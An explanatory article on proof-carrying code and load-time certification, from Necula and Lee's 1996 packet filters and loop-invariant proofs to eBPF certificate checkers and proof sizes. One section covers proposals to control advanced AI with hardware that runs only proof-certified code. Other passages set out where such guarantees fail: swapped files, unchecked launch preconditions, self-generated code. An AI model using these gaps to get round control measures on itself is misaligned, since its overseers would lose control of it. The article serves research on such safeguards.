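# Certifying programs at load time to keep the cost of proof checking small

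## What does it mean to certify a program at load time?

A program certified at load time arrives with a proof, in a form that a machine can check, that it obeys a certain rule. The receiving machine checks the proof once, when it loads the program into memory and before the first instruction runs. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed with no further checks of that rule. This helps protect computers that run programs their owners did not write and have no particular reason to trust. Owners could instead accept programs only from suppliers they trust, or have the machine check each risky operation as it comes up.

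Computer scientists call a program that comes with such a proof proof-carrying code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee tried it on small network filters inside an operating system. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI accelerators, specialised chips that train and run AI models, should refuse to run any program that lacks a proof. Whether that is practical depends a good deal on how much computation the checking takes.

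### A program that may write only in its own buffer

Whoever runs the machine first sets a safety policy, the precise rule that a program must obey. Suppose the policy lets a program write only inside its own 800-byte buffer. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) work through such a program in *Keel*. It uses eBPF, the Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system) after an automatic safety check. The program stores two records in the buffer, one directly after the other. The first takes up *n* bytes, where *n* can be anything from 0 to 800 and is not known in advance. The second starts at byte *n*, and the program gives it at most 800 − *n* bytes. The second record therefore ends at byte *n* + (800 − *n*) = 800 at the latest, so the program is safe for every *n*.

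The automatic check in Linux still rejects it. The check keeps a separate range for each quantity. The start of the second record and its length are each between 0 and 800, so its end is between 0 and 1600. Each range is correct, but together they don't capture that the start and the length depend on the same *n*.

A certificate can supply what is missing. It is the proof that comes with a program, or data from which the machine can rebuild the proof. In the eBPF Certificate Framework, a project that adds certificates to the Linux check, the operating-system kernel first computes a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the safety policy. Let P be the facts that hold when the program reaches the second write (here, 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 800), and let C be the requirement that the write ends no later than byte 800. The verification condition is "P implies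 C". The proof is by contradiction, starting from P and the negation of C and deriving a falsehood. For this program it takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only clear away conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The main steps replace 800 − *n* by 800 + (−*n*), cancel *n* against −*n*, and show that the write ends no later than byte 800, which contradicts the assumption that it goes past byte 800.

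The checker is the small trusted program (or circuit) that accepts or rejects a certificate. Here it goes through the list of steps in order. Each step names one of 50 permitted rules and the earlier steps it uses, and the checker confirms that the rule gives the stated conclusion. The last line must be a contradiction. The assumption must also match the formula that the operating-system kernel computed itself, because otherwise a supplier could attach a valid proof of something else.

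The guarantee holds even if the supplier is hostile and the software that found the proof is full of bugs. It depends only on the trusted computing base, the set of components that must be correct. These include the code that computes the verification condition, the mathematical description of how the machine does arithmetic, the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, and normally the checker itself. But the existing checker for these certificates is about five thousand lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalise it. The checker accepted some kinds of step without checking them, including one in the 33-step certificate above. They also showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program accepted. To fix this, they wrote a new checker and proved it correct in Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

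A certificate also covers only the safety policy as written, so a program that stays within its 800 bytes may still fill them with incorrect data.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is mechanical

A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, illustrate this with a proof of length 2*n* in which each symbol can take two values. There are 2^(2*n*) candidates, but if one can guess a useful halfway point and prove the two halves separately, there are only 2^*n* + 2^*n*. With *n* = 20, this reduces the number of candidates from about a trillion to about two million. However, guessing good halfway points takes insight, and there is no general recipe for it.

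The checker only reads the proof from start to finish and applies a fixed test to each step. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The verifier runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. In the eBPF example, an outside program called a solver searches for the proof, and Cai and colleagues prove that their checker's time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. This limit also matters for security, because a hostile supplier could otherwise send a certificate designed only to tie up the machine.

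However, linear-time checking is fast only if the proof is short, and a checker that accepts only the simplest logical steps can be tiny but needs long proofs. The eBPF certificates stay compact partly because seven of the 50 rules let the checker do a computation itself, such as simplifying a sum, instead of reading every step of it. These computations require extra code in the checker, which must also be correct. The 300-line figure is therefore a fair guide to how simple a checker can be, but not to how big a practical one will be.

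Finding proofs used to take a great deal of expert labour, but AI is quickly changing that. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of AI systems at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which one person directed AI agents that produced everything from application code to a processor design, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. This is tolerable because a small proof-checking core tests every proof and rejects wrong ones. AI doesn't reduce the work of checking, but it does weaken the old objection that certificates take too much labour to write.

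### Four moments at which a machine can enforce a rule

The 800-byte rule could in principle apply at any of four moments, which differ in what information is available.

Compile time is a good time to search for a proof because the source code and the developer's reasons for thinking the program safe are available, and the search can take as long as the developer likes. In a system called Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler runs a copy of the Linux check, finds where that check would fail, and adds the missing proofs to the program file. But compilation happens on the supplier's computer, so the recipient has to trust the supplier's account of what happened there unless the program comes with evidence.

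At load time the receiving machine has its own safety policy and the exact code it is about to run, but not the inputs. The certificate therefore has to hold for every possible input, just as the proof above holds for every *n* from 0 to 800. If the machine translates the program further after the check, as Linux does when it turns accepted eBPF programs into native machine code, the translator becomes part of the trusted computing base.

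On a GPU, the most common kind of AI accelerator, launching a program is a separate step between loading and running it. A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads execute at once, and software typically loads it once and then launches it many times with different inputs and sizes. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models GPU kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, and defines a launch as the program plus the arrangement of threads, the parameters, the layout of memory and its initial contents. Its proofs depend on launch preconditions, which are facts about the launch that must hold each time. For example, the proof for a kernel that multiplies an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix assumes that *M* and *K* are multiples of 16 and *N* is a multiple of 8. Other preconditions concern the alignment of addresses and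 whether two arrays overlap. A check at load time cannot settle these because the sizes and addresses don't exist yet, but a few lines of arithmetic at launch are enough to check many of them. If nobody checks them, the proof is still valid but may not apply to that run.

The last possibility is to check each operation as it happens. A run-time monitor is a mechanism that watches a program and stops or changes it when it is about to break a rule. Just before each write, it can compare the actual address with the limits of the buffer. It needs no proof because it checks the real values, but it must repeat the check at every write, and it has no information about what the program will do later. Some rules require run-time checks because they depend on events that have not happened when the program loads.

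### How the idea entered AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using proof-carrying code, an idea from operating systems, to control AI systems more capable than people. They observe that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false statement. They would therefore have the AI write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker, and build hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof. A GPU of this kind could run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's own specification. They want such hardware to become a global industry standard, with stricter specifications for greater risks.

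They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. It seems right that every property that really holds has a proof, but the argument puts no limit on the proof's length, which determines how much computation checking takes.

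Tegmark and Omohundro write that checking proofs takes little computation and can be done on inexpensive, very reliable hardware, either in advance or in real time as actions occur. They say checking would not slow programs down, because the operating system could remember which proofs it had already checked and would need to verify each program only on first use. They give no overhead figures for accelerators. Their answer also applies only to programs checked in advance. If each new action needs a proof, the checking recurs, and remembering old proofs helps only when the same proof comes up again. Several of the rules they suggest need recurring checks, such as allowing software to work only in certain places according to a GPS module, or requiring chips to receive a steady supply of authorisation tokens to keep running.

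They expect that powerful certified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for formal verification, and they call this part of the proposal controversial. Neural networks would instead discover algorithms and knowledge, which AI tools would then turn into conventional code with proofs. This matters a lot for what a certificate on an AI chip could achieve. A GPU runs a neural network as a series of fairly ordinary functions, such as matrix multiplications, with the network's learned numbers as data. One can prove that a multiplication stays inside its own memory whatever those numbers are, but that proof doesn't show whether the network will help someone build a weapon.

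Both men have kept to the programme since. Tegmark now argues against deploying the most powerful networks at all and for extracting verified software from them instead. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted this way grows with its intelligence. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, puts more weight on what he calls provable contracts, which are gatekeepers between an AI system and the things it acts on. They carry out a proposed action only if the accompanying proof checks. He cites a 708-line Python program as evidence that the checking can be fast, but again gives no measurements. He also suggests using cryptographic methods to compress a long proof into a very short certificate, which shifts work from the checker to whoever supplies the proof.

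### What accelerators on sale check today

As far as public documents show, the accelerators on sale check signatures on the programs they run but do not check proofs about them. A vendor's signature shows who issued the code and that nobody has altered it since, while a proof shows that the code obeys a stated rule, whoever wrote it.

NVIDIA offers attestation, a cryptographic procedure that establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip). According to NVIDIA, attestation on its Blackwell GPUs uses a private key fused into the chip at manufacture, and a remote service compares signed evidence from the machine with known-good reference values before a confidential job receives any secrets. The fields listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the hardware model, whether the firmware and driver versions match their references, and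 whether secure boot is on, all of which concern origin and configuration. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that secure boot restricts a device to firmware signed by the manufacturer, but ordinary software on the accelerator needs no such signature, and anyone can easily modify or replace it.

Some proposals go further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a scheme in which secure boot guarantees the presence of system software that checks whether AI models, data and code have required properties. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate "Guarantee Processor" that would monitor an accelerator and verify compliance with rules that the relevant parties can update. Either design could in principle include a proof checker. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes attestation of AI workloads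 for governance as requiring research and development.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years, and that new chips would take 2 to 5 years, including the time to saturate the stock in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the feature into the accelerator itself would take longer, with 3.7 to 7.9 years passing between the day a manufacturer starts work in earnest and the point when such chips displace older ones in frontier AI development.

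## How can one check before the start replace a check at every operation?

If a proof shows that every run-time check would succeed on every run, the machine can skip the checks without changing how the program behaves. Necula and Lee make this argument with an imaginary processor that works like the real one, except that before each read or write it tests whether the program may use that address. If the test fails, the imaginary processor has no next step and gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. Necula and Lee prove that a program with a valid certificate, started in a state the host has guaranteed, always either has a next step or has finished. The tests therefore never fail for such a program, so it behaves the same way on the real processor, which doesn't perform them.

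The host (the computer that receives the program) publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that computes a verification condition from machine code, the inference rules that a proof may use, and a precondition. The precondition states what the host guarantees each time it starts the program, such as which register holds the address of the data. If a program's certificate proves the verification condition that the host computed from the machine code, the host can call the program any number of times.

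The same check also catches most tampering in transit. If someone alters the code, the verification condition almost always changes, and the old proof no longer proves it. A few alterations, such as a harmless reordering of instructions, pass the check, but only when the proof is still valid for the altered program, which means that program is also safe.

The policy can be more detailed than "stay inside your own memory". In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating-system kernel keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Their seven-instruction program reads the tag and skips the write if the tag is zero. The program needs this test to do its job, and the proof relies on it, so the host doesn't have to add a second test before the write. Necula and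 Lee deliberately wrote the program awkwardly, reusing a register halfway through and doing an addition before it was clear that the result was needed. Their system still found the proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

### A loop over an array

The saving could be much larger in a loop, where one instruction may run millions of times. The following program adds up *n* numbers of 8 bytes each, stored one after another from address *a*:

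```
        i := 0
        s := 0
Loop:   if i >= n, jump to Done
        s := s + Mem[a + 8*i]
        i := i + 1
        jump to Loop
Done:   return s
```

Let P be the host's precondition: *n* is a whole number from 0 up to but not including 2^32, and the program may read the word at *a* + 8*k* for every whole number *k* from 0 to *n* − 1. A run-time system that knew nothing else about the program would insert a bounds check just before the read:

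```
        if i < 0 or i >= n, stop the program
```

With a million numbers in the array, that is a million extra tests.

To do without these checks, the host needs a formula that covers the whole loop. It can't get one by following the program step by step, because the number of iterations isn't known in advance. So the supplier attaches a loop invariant, a statement meant to be true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, together with P. It must include P because the host assumes nothing about the registers at the top of the loop beyond what the invariant states.

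The host then works backwards through the loop body, from the jump at the end to the test at the start. At each instruction it writes down what must be true just before that instruction for everything after it to be safe. The table leaves out P, which appears unchanged at every point because the loop alters neither *a* nor *n*.

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| At the jump back to Loop | 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* |
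| Before *i* := *i* + 1 | 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n* |
| Before the read | the program may read *a* + 8*i*, and 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n* |
| Before the test | if *i* < *n*, then the program may read *a* + 8*i*, and 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n* |

An assignment replaces the variable with its new value, a read adds a requirement, and a test adds an "if". When *i* ≥ *n*, the program returns, and this policy requires nothing at that point. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter, Necula instead goes through the code forwards, using symbols in place of numbers, and collects formulas of the same kind.

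The verification condition consists of two statements, which must hold for all values of *a*, *n*, *i* and *s* and all contents of memory:

- Entry: if P holds, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n*.
- Body: if P holds, 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then the program may read *a* + 8*i*, and 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n*.

Both have short proofs. The entry statement is true because *n* is not negative. In the body, *i* is a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1, so P allows the read. Since *i* is less than *n*, *i* + 1 is at most *n*. The processor adds modulo 2^64, so adding 1 to a large enough *i* would give 0. Necula and Lee's proof rules describe the processor's arithmetic rather than ordinary arithmetic because of this wraparound. P rules it out here because *i* stays below 2^32.

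One proof covers every iteration by induction. The entry statement shows that the invariant is true when execution first reaches the top of the loop. If the invariant is true on some arrival and the loop continues, the body statement shows that the next read is safe and that the invariant is true on the next arrival. So the invariant is true on every arrival, and every read is safe. The proof is the same few lines for any *n*. It covers every input that satisfies P because the two statements hold for all values of the variables.

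The host doesn't need to trust the supplier's invariant. Suppose the supplier claims that *i* is always 0. The entry statement could be proved, but the body statement would require *i* + 1 to be 0 as well, which is false. An empty invariant fails too, because it provides no facts for proving that the read is safe. If the supplier mistakenly writes the loop test as *i* > *n* instead of *i* ≥ *n*, the proof would have to show that the program may read *a* + 8*n*, one word past the end of the array, which P does not permit.

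A valid proof still exists even if the supplier forgets the line *i* := *i* + 1. For any *n* above 0, the program then keeps reading the first number forever, but every read is allowed. A host that requires programs to terminate must add a separate rule.

The hard part is finding the invariant. Necula and Lee's system could not do this, so they wrote invariants by hand and called this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Necula later notes that a compiler can produce the invariants itself when the policy only concerns data types. In 1996 they reported one real loop, in a checksum routine for internet packet headers with 39 instructions, 8 of them in the loop. The program and its certificate took up 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the operating system because it was hand-written to add 64 bits at a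 time. The proof would let an operating-system kernel accept such code from an untrusted source.

If a proof is too hard to find, the supplier can put a run-time check back in at the difficult spot. The check establishes the missing fact, which makes the rest of the proof easier. A certified program may therefore still contain some run-time checks.

### The packet filters of 1996

Necula and Lee, who introduced proof-carrying code, tested it mainly on network packet filters. A packet filter is a routine that an application gives to the operating-system kernel, which runs it on every incoming packet to decide whether the application should receive that packet. Packet filters suit a method that checks code once, at load time, because they are short and run very often.

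The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All the filter's jumps had to go forwards, which rules out loops and so guarantees that it finishes. It also could not modify certain registers. The host guaranteed that each packet was at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network, and that the packet and the scratch area did not overlap.

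They wrote four heavily optimised filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the time. The fourth, for example, computes the port number's position in the packet with one shift, one mask and one addition. The binary sizes below include the code, the proof and a table for decoding the proof.

| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Binary size (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) | Memory for checking (KB) |
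|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Necula and Lee report that checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds on a 175-megahertz machine, using a checker of about five pages of C. Finding a proof took thousands of times as long, 5 to 10 seconds when the programmer didn't have to step in. They describe their theorem prover as a toy, and it sometimes got stuck until someone gave it a simple fact about arithmetic.

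They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three other ways of making a filter safe. The Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard approach, uses an interpreter to run filters written in a restricted language and checks each memory access at run time. Software fault isolation inserts instructions that keep memory accesses inside a permitted region. Modula-3 is a programming language with built-in safety rules, and its compiler adds bounds checks wherever it can't show that they are unnecessary.

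The certified filters had the shortest run time per packet. The Berkeley filters were about 10 times slower, and the certified filters ran about 25% faster than those with software fault isolation. But checking the proof takes much longer than starting up any of the alternatives, so a certified filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. If checking takes time *V* and each packet then takes *d* less time, the number of packets needed is about *V*/*d*. For filter 4, checking took 1.71 milliseconds, and the number needed was 1,200 against the Berkeley version, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The savings were therefore roughly 1.4, 0.16 and 0.06 microseconds per packet. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even against software fault isolation the certified filter made up the checking time in about 28 seconds.

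The comparison with software fault isolation best shows how much time the checks themselves take, because it used the same hand-written code with checks added. The tenfold gap with the Berkeley Packet Filter probably comes mostly from the overhead of interpreting a filter instead of running it directly, and a compiler could remove much of that overhead. The gap with Modula-3 reflects both the time spent on checks and the quality of the compiler. Necula and Lee could not tell that compiler that packets are at least 64 bytes long, so it left in checks that their own proofs made unnecessary.

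Even the comparison with software fault isolation was not quite equal, because the slower filters also enforced a looser rule. To make the method work, the researchers placed each packet in a 2,048-byte block and let the filter read the whole block. They also wrote certificates for these filters to prove that the inserted checks were sufficient. These proofs were about as large as those for the filters without inserted checks and took about as long to check.

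The experiment showed that the method works on real, heavily optimised machine code, and that the time spent on the initial check can be recovered within seconds. It is weaker evidence about large programs, because the longest of the four filters had 47 instructions and none contained a loop.

### What must still be true when the program runs

The proof covers particular bytes, running on a particular model of the machine, from a starting state that satisfies the precondition. If any of these differs in the actual run, the guarantee no longer holds.

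If the host checks a program file and then reads the file again to run it, an attacker can swap the file in between. Changing *i* ≥ *n* to *i* > *n*, for example, would make the loop read past the end of the array even though the host had found a valid proof for the original file. The host therefore has to copy the program to a place where nobody else can write, then check and run that copy.

A GPU kernel checked in PTX never meets this condition exactly because, as with eBPF, a translator still has to turn it into machine code. Koska and colleagues say their approach requires trusting the specification of what the kernel should compute, the preconditions, their model of PTX, the program that reads PTX into Lean, and Lean's proof checker. A guarantee about the chip would require either trusting the translator too or carrying out the proof on the machine code.

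The code must also stay the same after the check. In Necula and Lee's model, the program is a fixed list of instructions separate from memory, so no write can alter it. A real computer stores instructions in memory, so a program whose writable area overlapped its own code could overwrite its loop test while obeying every rule about where it may write. The packet filters couldn't do this because they could write only to the 16-byte scratch area. The host must still stop other programs from altering the code while it is loaded.

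A program can also generate new code as it runs, by writing instructions into a buffer it is allowed to use and then jumping to them. The verification condition doesn't cover these instructions because they didn't exist at load time. Necula and Lee avoid this problem by accepting only jumps to fixed places within the program. A host that allows generated code has to keep the buffer non-executable until it has checked the new instructions, and it has to repeat the check each time the program generates more.

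The model of the machine can be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. In the example of the table with tags, the program reads the tag in its third instruction and writes the data word in its sixth. In the model, nothing else changes memory between those two instructions. If another process sets the tag to zero in that time, the program writes to a word that is now read-only. Necula and Lee mention a version of the policy that could deal with this, in which the tag is a lock that the program must acquire before writing and release before it finishes.

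Such assumptions matter a great deal on a GPU, where thousands of threads share memory. *LARK* (2026), a system for proving GPU kernels correct in Lean, includes an example in which 32 threads load parts of two matrices into shared memory and then multiply them. If the kernel lacks one synchronisation step, a thread may overwrite data that the others have not finished reading. The faulty kernel can still pass every test, because a given GPU may happen to run the operations in the right order even though PTX does not guarantee that order. A proof based on an accurate model of PTX would fail, exposing the mistake. If the model wrongly included the guarantee, the checker would accept the faulty kernel. *LARK* takes some facts about the hardware on trust, such as that the chip's matrix unit computes what the Lean definition specifies. It keeps the list of these assumptions short and fixed, and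 excludes anything an AI agent writes.

Necula and Lee also deliberately left caches, timing and interrupts out of their model. The model is still adequate for a rule about memory access, but their proofs couldn't show that a program doesn't leak a secret through its running time.

Finally, the launch preconditions must hold every time. For the array loop, the launch precondition is P. If the caller passes *n* = 1,000 for an array of 900 numbers, the last 100 reads fall outside the array. This risk was small for the packet filters, because the operating-system kernel that relied on the precondition also called the filter and supplied each packet's address and length. On an accelerator, the software that launches a GPU kernel may be no more trustworthy than whoever wrote the kernel. In that case, something the host trusts must check the preconditions at each launch.

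The time these checks take depends on how one states the precondition. P makes a separate claim about each of the *n* words, and testing them one by one would take as long as the run-time checks it was meant to replace. But if the host keeps a record of where each array starts and how long it is, it only needs to compare *a* and *n* with that record. For an array of 1,000 numbers, a couple of comparisons then replace 1,000 bounds checks. The programmer can also write some preconditions into the program, as in the *LARK* example, where the GPU kernel fixes the number of threads in a block at 32. In either case the facts must stay true until the run ends. If the host frees the array and gives the memory to another program while the loop is running, the remaining reads are no longer safe, even though *a* and *n* were correct at launch.

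## How large are the proofs, and how long do they take to check?

In the packet filters of 1996, the proof and its decoding table took up 4 to 11 times as much space as the machine code. That is acceptable for a filter of 47 instructions, but in larger systems the size of the proofs can end a project. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (2021), Nelson, Wang and Torlak wanted the supplier of an eBPF program to send a proof, so that Linux would only have to check the proof. They worried that bugs in the existing Linux check could let malicious programs through. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs turned out to be very large and the project ended.

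Certificates can be much smaller than this, because a checker can reconstruct large parts of a proof. But the checker then usually does more work or contains more code that must be correct.

### What fills an 852-byte certificate

The certificate for the program with the 800-byte buffer is 852 bytes long, or 213 four-byte words. It contains a short header, then the terms that the proof is about, such as 800 − *n*, and then the 33 steps. Each step consists of one word for the rule, followed by one word for each earlier step, term or number it uses. In the table, *n* is the length of the first record and *t* is the byte at which the second record ends.

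| Steps | What they establish | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false | compares the two numbers |
| 1 | *n* + (800 + −*n*) = 800 | adds up the terms on each side and compares the results |
| 2 | 800 − *n* = 800 + −*n* | the same |
| 3–22 | the second record starts at byte *n* | removes conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers |
| 23 | *t* = *n* + (800 + −*n*) | puts steps 22 and 2 into the definition of *t* |
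| 24 | *t* = 800 | chains steps 23 and 1 |
| 25–27 | 800 < *t* is false | replaces *t* by 800 and uses step 0 |
| 28–29 | *t* > 800 is false | turns the comparison round, using a table of known equations |
| 30 | the assumption that the write goes past the end | compares it with the formula from the operating-system kernel |
| 31 | *t* > 800 | takes this part out of the assumption |
| 32 | a contradiction | combines steps 31 and 29 |

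The proof never uses the fact that *n* is at most 800, because the sum in step 1 is 800 whatever *n* is.

Most steps omit their conclusion. The last step takes 12 bytes and contains only a rule name and the numbers 31 and 29, from which the checker derives the contradiction.

The certificate also stores each term only once, and anything else that uses the term refers to its position. This saves very little in this example, but it can save far more in others. Suppose a proof defines *x*₁ as *x*₀ + *x*₀, *x*₂ as *x*₁ + *x*₁, and so on up to *x*₃₀. Written out in full, *x*₃₀ contains *x*₀ more than a billion times. With sharing, each definition needs three words, and the whole series takes 364 bytes.

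The checker then has to avoid writing such a term out in full. If it compared two of them piece by piece, a certificate of a few hundred bytes could take a billion steps to check. Keel, the checker that Cai and colleagues wrote and proved correct, uses a table to ensure that each term is stored at only one position. Keel can therefore test whether two terms are equal by comparing two numbers. The table takes up about 4 of the 13 kilobytes of memory that Keel needs for a typical certificate.

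### Shorter proofs and longer checkers

A proof also gets shorter if a single step can do more. In the patch series *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), Hao Sun of ETH Zurich, who developed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) with Zhendong Su, points out that two rules would be enough in theory. One translates arithmetic on numbers into logic on single bits, and the other combines two logical statements into a third. The checker supports dozens more only because they make proofs smaller. In Step 1 above, for example, a rule for adding up terms cancels *n* in one step. Without it, the certificate would have to spell out the rearrangement or go through the addition bit by bit. To support the addition rule, the checker has to add correctly even when a number gets too large and wraps around.

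Necula and Rahul went much further in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001). Their certificate is a string of bits called an oracle string, and the checker itself searches for the proof. At each point it looks for rules that could prove the current goal. If only one rule fits, the checker applies it and reads nothing from the string. If four rules fit, it reads two bits to choose one.

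One goal in the array loop is that the program may read *a* + 8*i* and that *i* + 1 ≤ *n*. If the only applicable rule is the one that splits an "and" into its two halves, that step needs no bits. The certificate needs bits only where the checker would otherwise have to guess. If the bits are wrong, the search gets stuck and the checker rejects the program, so a bad bit string can't make it accept an unsafe program.

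Necula and Rahul tested oracle strings on machine code compiled from Java, with a policy about data types. The strings averaged 12% of the size of the code. They were 30 times smaller than earlier proofs for such programs, which must therefore have been about 3.6 times as large as the code. But the checker has to match goals against rules throughout, so the matching code becomes part of the trusted computing base. The method works best when few rules fit each goal, which is often true for data types because the form of a goal largely determines the next step. It would be poorly suited to arithmetic, where many rearrangements are usually possible.

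 The 12% figure therefore tells us little about proofs like the one for the 800-byte buffer.

Java itself uses a very small certificate, the stack map. Before a Java virtual machine runs a program, it checks the data types, for example that the program never treats a number as a reference to an object. One pass is enough for code without jumps, but where several paths meet, the original method had to go over the code repeatedly until the types stopped changing. Since Java 6, compilers have added a stack map, which lists the types of all variables and intermediate results at each place a jump can reach. The virtual machine can then confirm the listed types in one pass.

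For the array loop, the entry at the label Loop would record that *i* and *n* are integers and *a* is an array. This is a loop invariant about types only. An entry can take one byte if the variables have the same types as in the previous entry. Sun Microsystems, which created Java, put the increase in file size at about 5% in its specification for phones and other small devices. The checker shrank from about 50 kilobytes of machine code to about 10, because it no longer had to infer the types.

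Stack maps are small partly because they prove little. They do not show that *i* is inside the array, so the virtual machine must check the bounds at each read unless its compiler can show that the check is unnecessary. Linux requires more of an eBPF program. Before running the program, the kernel checks that it cannot make a bad memory access.

### Proofs only where the Linux check fails

The Linux check, the eBPF verifier, follows each path through a program. It records a range for each register and which bits are known, but this still loses information. Sun gives a short example that starts with a random 32-bit number. The program applies an arithmetic right shift of 31 places, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of the result and −134, which gives either 0 or −134. The program branches away if the value is 0, so on the remaining path the value must be −134. It next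 tests whether the value is −136, which is impossible.

The verifier doesn't detect that this is impossible, because its record of known bits still allows about 268 million values on that path, including −136. It therefore examines code that can never run, finds that this code reads an uninitialized register, and rejects the program.

Developers then have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it. Even a small change by the compiler can cause an acceptable program to be rejected. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error messages make repairs difficult. A message gives the place where the verifier stopped, which may be some distance from where it lost the necessary information.

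BCF leaves the analysis to the verifier and uses a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. Sun had outlined this approach in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024). The verifier first reanalyzes the instructions that produced the problematic value, recording each result as an exact formula instead of a range. From these formulas it computes the verification condition, then pauses and passes the condition to software outside the operating-system kernel, where a solver called cvc5 looks for a proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues from where it stopped, either with a narrower range or with the path shown to be impossible.

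The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, and none of them need to be correct. However, the trusted computing base does include the approximately 1,400 lines of the verifier that the patch series changes, mostly to record the formulas and build the condition.

With BCF, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of eBPF in Linux, asked on the developers' mailing list how the 512 related to the roughly 1,500 program files in BCF's collection. Many of those files seemed to him to fail in similar ways. Sun replied that there were 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source code with different settings. He had counted files as different if the verifier processed a different number of instructions or states. This removes exact repeats, but the 512 programs may still represent far fewer separate problems. Sun had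 not managed to sort all the failures into categories. His rough list includes values outside the permitted memory range, which a proof about numbers can address, but also programs that are too large for the verifier.

The proof for the example with −136 has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long. The program has nine instructions of eight bytes each, so the proof is about 240 times as large as the code. This ratio is far worse than for the packet filters of 1996, but the comparison is a little unfair because in most programs the verifier needs no proof for most instructions. Each step takes about 24 bytes here and about 26 in the 800-byte example, so the proofs differ in size almost entirely because of the number of steps. Shifts and bit masks probably need more steps because the rule for adding up terms doesn't help with them.

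In Sun's test collection, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about 3 seconds to check. His patch for the checker, *Add bcf_checker top-level workflow* (2025), limits proofs to 8 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, or about 8.4 megabytes. The largest proof was therefore about as large as the checker allows, and some conditions may need larger ones.

### Making the proof on demand or in advance

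BCF produces its proofs while the program is loading. It therefore makes only the proofs the verifier needs, and each one fits the condition that the receiving machine's version of Linux has just computed. But that machine has to run a solver or have access to one, and the program can't start until the solver finishes.

Proof-Carrying BPF moves the proof search to the compiler, which uses its own copy of the verifier and stores the proofs in the program file. The developer runs the search once, however many machines load the program, and those machines need only the checker.

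Storing the proofs makes the file larger, though. When Cai and colleagues loaded BCF's 1,588 files, the checker processed 276,604 certificates, an average of 174 per file. At a typical size of 744 bytes, these would add about 130 kilobytes to a file if no certificate occurred twice. The compiler's copy of the verifier must also match the one on the receiving machine. If a new version of Linux computes a slightly different condition, the stored proof may no longer fit. The verifier would then reject a safe program, which is a nuisance but not a security problem.

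VEP, a system by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025), also does the difficult work in advance, but it relies more on the programmer, who adds annotations to the source code. A tool uses these annotations to verify the program. A compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs together, and a small checker in the operating-system kernel checks the result. The annotations take work to write, but they let people prove things that an automatic solver might not be able to.

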